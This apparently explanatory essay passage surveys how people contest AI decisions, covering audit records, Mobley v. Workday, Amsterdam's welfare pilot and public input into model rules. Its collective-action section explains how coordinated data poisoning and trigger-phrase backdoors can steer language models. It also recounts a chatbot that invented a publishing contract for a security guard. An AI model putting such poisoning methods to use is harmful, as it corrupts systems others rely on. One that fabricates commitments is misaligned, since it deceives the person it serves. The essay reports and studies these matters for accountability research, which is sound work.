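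- if the attacks are stronger, strength = v − v × (A − S)
- if the support is stronger, strength = v + (1 − v) × (S − A)

Here v is the option's starting score, A the combined strength of the attacks on it and S the combined strength of its support. The software applies the same calculation to any argument that other arguments support or attack.

Suppose the claim "invite this applicant" starts with a strength of 0.5 and needs a final strength of at least 0.5 to succeed. Relevant experience supports it with a strength of 0.6, and a two-year career break attacks it with a strength of 0.7. The claim's final strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.6) = 0.45, so the applicant is rejected. The applicant then shows that the break was for training in the same field, and the reviewer enters this as an attack on the career-break argument with a strength of 0.8. This reduces the strength of the career-break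 argument to 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.14. The claim's final strength rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.14) = 0.73, and the applicant gets an interview.

The explanation is accurate because it is the calculation that produced the decision. The employer can also add the training exception to the general arguments, so that it applies to later applicants who don't complain. Under Robodebt, by contrast, one person's successful appeal didn't change anyone else's case.

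Dejl and colleagues tested the idea on treatments for glioblastoma, a brain tumour, using 360 invented patients and nine treatments. They examined the mistakes for one patient, adjusted some scores and clarified two descriptions. Agreement with the correct recommendations rose from 80 to 88 percent across all the patients. This only matched the result of the same language model answering directly, but the direct answers came without comparable scores or descriptions that people could correct.

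The researchers knew the right answers and chose the changes themselves, and no patients or doctors used the system. A bad correction would spread as widely as a good one, so a decision-maker should try each change on past cases first. Agreement also varied greatly with the set-up, from 44 to 88 percent across the versions they tried. A language model still writes the arguments and sets the scores, so its preferences can affect both, though they are easier to find in a shared list of arguments than in thousands of separate decisions.

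### Agents, records and the companies behind them

With an agent, the mistake may happen long before the decision. Suppose a recruitment agent searches the web for an applicant and finds a court report about someone with the same name. The agent mentions the case in a summary, and a second model scores the summary. The rejection refers only to "concerns about reliability". What-if access to the second model wouldn't help, because the applicant's CV is accurate. Running the agent again might not help either, since the web page or the model may have changed.

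The applicant needs a record of what the agent read and did. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) describes a design for one. Its agents label data from heating and cooling equipment, but much of the design would suit decisions about people. The record keeps the evidence, each argument and its source, the model version, the scores before and after review, and every change a named reviewer made. Rejected arguments stay in the record. An auditor can recalculate the result from the stored arguments without running a model again, though this checks only the calculation, not the quality of the arguments.

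Akhtar and Freeman, who work for a database company and an equipment manufacturer, designed the record for the manufacturer's staff. An affected person would need a readable copy that included the pages the agent had used and the instructions it had followed. The applicant could then see the court report and answer that it concerned someone else. The instructions may be trade secrets, but European courts already have a procedure for weighing claims of trade secrecy.

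The software company or the developer may hold this record instead of the employer. Similarly, in the SCHUFA case, a lender made the decision but a credit bureau knew the reasons. An employer could avoid this problem by requiring its suppliers to keep the records, announce model updates and rerun disputed cases on the version that made the decision. Abiri recommends publishing change logs for the rules that AI systems follow. These logs would also show applicants whether the rules had changed since their rejection.

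A record is of limited use if nobody has to respond to it. Ji recounts how a chatbot convinced a security guard in Guangdong, China, that he had a publishing contract for his poems, with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and gave him a place to meet an agent. The chatbot had invented both the contract and the appointment. The guard printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation. He at least had the whole exchange and knew which company to visit, while someone whom an AI recruitment agent silently passes over has no such record and doesn't know which company to ask.

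### Appeals and outside evaluators

Appeals also help people who oversee advanced AI systems by revealing errors in real use that the developer did not look for. But they catch only harms that someone notices and can trace. A borrower can notice a false debt, but not that a sentence about religion would have made approval 3.7 points more likely, an effect that took thousands of paired tests to detect.

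Outside evaluators can run such tests if developers give them access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic compared the six to the examiners who work inside banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

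In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These evaluators can see far more than a rejected applicant and can criticise the developer in public. But the applicant is not a party to either arrangement, and a critical report wouldn't reopen their case. Evaluators inside a developer may never see the employer's instructions or the web page about the wrong person, because those mistakes happen later, when the employer uses the model.

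An employer that upholds an applicant's appeal could, with the applicant's consent, send the record to the AI developer and its evaluators, who could test whether the same mistake happens to others. Employers might hesitate to share evidence of their own errors, so a contract or law would probably have to require it. Sharing these records would give affected people some influence over what evaluators examine, but none over the rules the developer sets for its models. Abiri argues that good procedures can make a private company's power less arbitrary but don't give it the public authority to set those rules.

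## What the affected public can change together

Individual appeals are a poor way to change a threshold, or a model that disadvantages a whole group. People have therefore tried suing together, coordinating the data they supply, and advising on systems before anyone uses them.

### Five things to change

A group might want to change a single decision, the data, the threshold, whether an organisation uses the system at all, or how a general-purpose model behaves for everyone. Its chances of success depend on whether it has a recognised right to raise the matter and get an answer (standing), knows enough to make a case (information), and can get a result that the decision-maker has to comply with (binding effect). Australians who took a Robodebt notice to the tribunal had all three, but only for their own debt.

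| What people want to change | Standing | Information | Binding effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | The affected person, where the law gives a right to review | Often only part of the file | Varies, and may stop at correcting a record |
| The data | Each person, for their own record | Their own record, but rarely the training data | Only for corrections to their own record |
| The threshold | Usually nobody outside the organisation | Rarely published | None, unless a law or regulator limits it |
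| Whether an organisation uses the system | Regulators, and people who can sue over unlawful use | More if a court or regulator orders disclosure | Yes, if a court or regulator finds the use unlawful |
| How a general-purpose model behaves | Regulators on some points, and the public if the developer invites it | Whatever the developer publishes | None from public input alone |

The threshold is especially hard to contest. Everyone the invented bank refuses at a score of 37 could benefit from a lower threshold, but those with accurate files can't point to a mistake, because the bank followed its own policy.

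### Suing as a group: Mobley v. Workday

Mobley v. Workday is the best-known attempt to challenge a hiring system on behalf of a group. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools and that all of them rejected him.

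His case relies on disparate impact, the legal theory that a seemingly neutral practice can be discriminatory if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. The plaintiffs now have to identify the practice, show a significant disparity and show that the practice caused it.

No single applicant can tell from their own rejections whether hiring software discriminates. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' figures of more than 356 million applications through Workday and more than 27 million job offers in 2024. At that rate, 100 average applications would bring seven or eight offers. But people who send hundreds of applications are often those who keep being rejected, for whatever reason, so a long run of rejections proves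 little. Suppose the software rates 36 percent of younger applicants as a good match but only 30 percent of equally qualified older ones. Chance could easily produce that gap among 100 applicants from each age group, but almost never among 10,000 from each.

The plaintiffs first had to show that they could sue Workday, since employers make the final decisions. Law and the Workplace (2025) reports that in July 2024 the court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. Without that ruling, someone rejected by 100 employers might have had to sue each one separately. Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools do not make hiring decisions and that its customers keep full control.

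In June 2026, the court also allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday can be held liable under that law for its own part in the screening, whether or not an employer is also liable. The judge threw out one plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiff had added it without permission.

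In May 2025, the judge gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to bring the age claim together. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains that whether the system disadvantages older applicants is a question with one answer for the whole group, even if they had different qualifications and applied to different employers. Workday had speculated that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. The judge replied that people shouldn't be kept from hearing about the case because the alleged discrimination was widespread. At this stage, the approval only allowed the plaintiffs to notify others, who then had to opt in.

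More than 15,000 people have joined the lawsuit against Workday. In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify nationwide classes for claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On 10 November, Workday opposed that request and asked the judge to break up the existing group suing over age discrimination. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's hiring software discriminates.

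### What the plaintiffs can't find out

The plaintiffs have standing but lack information. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over the data from its own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. They recommend that other companies put lawyers in charge of bias testing to get the same protection. A company can then tell the public that it tests for bias while withholding the results from people the bias may have harmed.

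The magistrate judge also found that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data, although some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. The plaintiffs did win access to official reports on Workday's own workforce. Workday hires with the same tools, so the reports could show whether the company knew of possible disparities.

In its November filings, Workday argued that there was no evidence its AI had scored most of the 15,000 people. It added that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it. Both arguments may succeed in court, but missing data doesn't show that the software treated older applicants fairly.

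Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report rejection or silence both from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak evidence, because people who joined the case over their rejections would probably report rejections from both groups. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants of similar ability advanced at each kind of employer.

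A group case also depends on its lawyers. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in January 2026 the judge said the evidence indicated that the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". Regulators are unlikely to act in their place. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that an April 2025 executive order directed two federal agencies that enforce civil rights law to stop using disparate impact. If the plaintiffs win, however, the judgment will bind Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organisations use.

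### Changing the data together

People can also put pressure on a company through the data it learns from. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) describes research on "data leverage", which includes withholding data in a data strike and coordinating to change it. Striking is easiest for people who can go elsewhere. In a simple economic model described in *Performative Prediction* (2023), two firms that offer identical services have no power to steer their users. Striking is harder for someone claiming welfare, who has only one agency to deal with, or for a job applicant, who won't get the job without submitting a CV.

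Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how large a group has to be to change a model by altering its data. Suppose freelancers want a website's model to label them as database administrators. The members agree on a harmless mark, such as an unusual dash, and put it in their CVs. They also arrange for the training data to label those CVs "database administrator". The website then trains its model on

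training data = α × members' altered data + (1 − α) × ordinary data

Here α is the share of people who take part. If the model is the best possible one for this data, the plan's success rate is at least

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × ξ

S(α) is the chance that the model gives the wanted label to a randomly chosen CV once someone adds the mark. ξ is the share of ordinary CVs that already carry the mark.

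If 1,000 of 100,000 CVs come from members, and 1 in every 1,000 ordinary CVs has the mark by chance, then 99 of the other 99,000 people have it. The success rate is then at least 1 − 99/1,000, or 90.1 percent. The members are likely to influence the model because they greatly outnumber everyone else who uses the mark.

Hardt and colleagues call the smallest share of people that can reach a chosen success rate the critical mass. For a target rate S*, the formula guarantees that a group is large enough if

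α ≥ ξ / (1 − S* + ξ)

| Ordinary CVs that already have the mark | Members sufficient for 90% success, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 9,100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 100 |

A group can therefore be very small if its mark is rare enough. Changing the label is harder than adding the mark. An applicant can edit a CV but usually can't edit the employer's verdict on it, and a borrower can't record a default as a repayment. Hardt and colleagues also studied a plan in which only people who already have the label the group wants add the mark. This plan needs more members, and it works badly when the rest of the CV strongly suggests a different label.

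They tested both plans on a small language model that predicted IT skills from CVs, using 25,000 CVs from a freelancing website for training. When members could change the labels, fewer than 125 altered CVs were enough to control the prediction consistently. When members could change only the text, they needed about 10 percent of the people who had the skill, or between 1 and 5 percent of all the CVs. Even then, the model listed the skill but didn't reliably rank it first.

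Larger language models can be as easy to influence as smaller ones. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 planted documents were enough to make each model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. This fits the formula, since almost nobody else uses the trigger phrase. But making a model produce gibberish is very different from making it judge applicants more fairly.

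### Getting people to join, and keeping others out

Real groups are less disciplined than the ones in the formula. *Sync or Sink* (2025) found that mistakes in carrying out a plan weaken it, especially mistakes that affect the labels, so organisers may do better with a small, well-coordinated group than a large, poorly coordinated one. Groups can also cancel each other out if they attach the same mark to different labels. The calculations in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) add the support of groups that attach the mark to the same label and subtract the support of groups that attach it to a different label.

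People also have a reason to let others do the work. Hardt and colleagues suppose that joining has a cost c and that outsiders get a share γ of the members' benefit. Joining is then worthwhile only if

S(α) > c / (1 − γ)

If the burden of joining is 20 percent of the full benefit, and people who don't join still get half the benefit, people should join once the success rate exceeds 0.4. If people who don't join get 90 percent of the benefit, the success rate would have to exceed 2, which is impossible, so nobody joins. A mark that anyone can copy comes close to this second case.

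Some groups manage to act together. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024) studies fans who jointly work out how platforms' algorithms behave and then coordinate their activity across several platforms and cultures. But the paper cites the economist Mancur Olson's point that people with a shared interest often fail to act on it without organisation and incentives. Fans already have a community, whereas people refused loans usually don't know who else was refused.

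A more serious objection is that manipulators can use the same method. The formula doesn't depend on whether the label is deserved, so a company selling fake CVs could use it as well as underpaid freelancers could. Hardt and colleagues say their approach isn't adversarial, because members are pursuing legitimate interests that differ from the firm's, but they acknowledge that it is technically close to data poisoning. *Performative Prediction* mentions work on helping underrepresented musicians get heard and on raising prices on ride-hailing platforms. Both aims are easy to sympathise with, though other musicians would lose some listeners and passengers would pay more.

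The objection seems decisive for loans. If reliable borrowers trained the invented bank's model to treat a mark as a sign of reliability, people who couldn't repay would copy the mark. The group would be gaming the model just as an individual might, and the bank would be right to filter the mark out. No rule requires a company to leave planted patterns in its data, so any gain may last only until the company next cleans that data.

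Groups can avoid this objection by pooling honest information. Hardt and colleagues note that members who combine their records can estimate what the company's data looks like, which no individual could do. Rejected applicants could pool their ages, qualifications and results in the same way. They would still need records from people who succeeded, because rejections alone can't show who had the better chance.

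### Asking welfare recipients first: Amsterdam

A public body can also ask affected people for their views before it uses a system. Amsterdam did so with Smart Check, a model meant to flag welfare applications that might contain errors or fraud for staff to investigate. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) describe the case in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

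The city took more care than most. It chose a type of model that people can inspect, used 15 features, and left out nationality, gender and age. In early tests, the model still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. The developers changed the weight of cases in the training data until most of that gap disappeared.

The city also presented the plan to its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes people on benefits and their advocates. The council opposed it. Members questioned whether fraud was common enough to justify the system and feared that it would discriminate. The city went ahead with a pilot anyway.

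In 2023, Smart Check scored about 1,600 real applications over roughly three months. The model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than the city's caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Amsterdam ended the project that November.

The Participation Council had a forum and a good deal of information, but no veto. Measurements of bias, rather than the council's advice, stopped the pilot. Those measurements addressed only part of the council's objection, because a model with no measurable bias could still have been unnecessary. After a good pilot, the city could have adopted the model without the council's agreement. Even so, the affected people objected before the system became routine, whereas people who received Robodebt notices had to object after the government had demanded the money.

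### Public input into general models

Employers, banks and welfare agencies increasingly build on a few general-purpose language models, so the developers' rules for those models can affect decisions in many places at once. Some developers have asked the public what the rules should be.

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In 2023, it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit organisation, to draw up another from public input. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI*. About 1,000 American adults submitted 1,127 statements proposing rules for an AI system and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. Roughly half the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity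 and accessibility, and more often described good behaviour to encourage than bad behaviour to avoid.

The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. The two did equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the public's model showed less bias across nine social categories, including age and disability. Public input therefore measurably changed a model's behaviour, but that model was a research experiment, and the researchers decided who could take part, which statements to remove and how to turn the rest into principles. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respecting disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution.

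OpenAI tried something similar with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to sensitive questions, and compared their preferences with what the document would recommend. The two mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI's staff drafted possible changes, then adopted some and postponed or rejected others. Participants could influence the document's wording, but the company decided which disagreements would lead to changes.

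Citizens' assemblies give people more time to learn and argue. In 2024, the Belgian government brought together 60 randomly selected residents for three weekends to discuss AI in the European Union. Random selection makes such a group more representative than a company's volunteers or a campaign's supporters. Its members can also question experts before they reach a view. The Belgian assembly's conclusions were still only recommendations, which politicians could ignore.

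### Legitimacy without power

Critics have long objected that consultation can make a decision look more acceptable without giving anyone power over it. Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) classed consultation with no guarantee of influence as tokenism. Abiri makes a related point about private companies that copy public institutions. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, reviews the company's content decisions and publishes reasoned opinions. This can help justify how Meta uses its power over speech, but it doesn't justify Meta having that power.

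Abiri uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense of a widespread belief that those in power use their power rightfully. This strengthens the criticism, because if a survey of 1,000 people convinces everyone else that the public wrote a model's rules, the company gains legitimacy even if it ignored every proposal it disliked.

Defenders of such procedures reply that limited influence is better than none. Even Abiri accepts that the procedures can teach companies to give public reasons. A single changed rule can affect hundreds of millions of conversations, more than most court cases could reach. Both sides have a point, and a company could show which side is right about its own procedure by committing in advance either to adopt any proposal that wins a stated level of support or to publish its reasons for refusing. Abiri would go further and place the rules of AI systems under binding public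 law, with ways for affected people to challenge and shape them.

The company also chooses the questions. Ji distinguishes between selecting an option and "opting", the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's term for taking up a life-changing decision as one's own. A system can offer many options while its designers have already decided what counts as need, merit or risk. Someone who chooses among the careers an AI system ranks as realistic may never learn which ones it left out. Similarly, people who rank four answers from a chatbot can say which is best, but not whether a welfare office should use the chatbot at all. Amsterdam's Participation Council was able to raise that kind of question because the city had asked its members about the project as well as its settings.

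Ji proposes three duties for those who build such systems. They should admit the limits of prediction, fit guidance to people's different circumstances, and acknowledge and repair the loss of alternatives when the guidance fails. The duty of repair would be the hardest to enforce. A student who chose computer science because AI made it look like a safe career might find that AI has taken over the entry-level work. Nobody can say with confidence what the student would otherwise have done, or how much of the choice was due to an AI system.

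### Votes that bind, and how the means compare

Americans have recently won binding votes about AI, but the votes were over data centres. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that on 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) identifies Harwood, North Dakota, as the industry's only win. Opponents worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

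Unlike participants in the AI companies' exercises, these voters had a legal right to decide, the subject was local enough for them to judge, and the result was binding. But stopping a data centre doesn't change any decision made with the models that would have run there. The company can build somewhere else, and the invented bank would still use its threshold of 40.

Group lawsuits rank first among the methods that can change decisions. The law gives the plaintiffs standing, courts can force companies to disclose at least some evidence, and a judgment is binding. Their weaknesses are missing data and delay. Mobley's case will be four years old by the hearing in March 2027.

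Consultation before deployment comes next when a public body does it openly. Affected people can get information early and object to the whole system, but they can't force the body to act on their objection. Public input into general models ranks lower because the company decides whom to invite, what to ask and what to adopt. Coordinated data action comes last. Anyone can try it without permission, but participants have to guess how the model works, and the company can undo the result without telling them.

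A city could let residents decide whether its welfare office may score applicants at all, which would combine the strengths of a vote and a consultation. Amsterdam's pilot produced the kind of evidence voters would need, including who was wrongly flagged and whether caseworkers did any worse than the system. Such a vote would still need legal limits, because people on benefits are a minority of the electorate and the majority might approve a system that will never score them.
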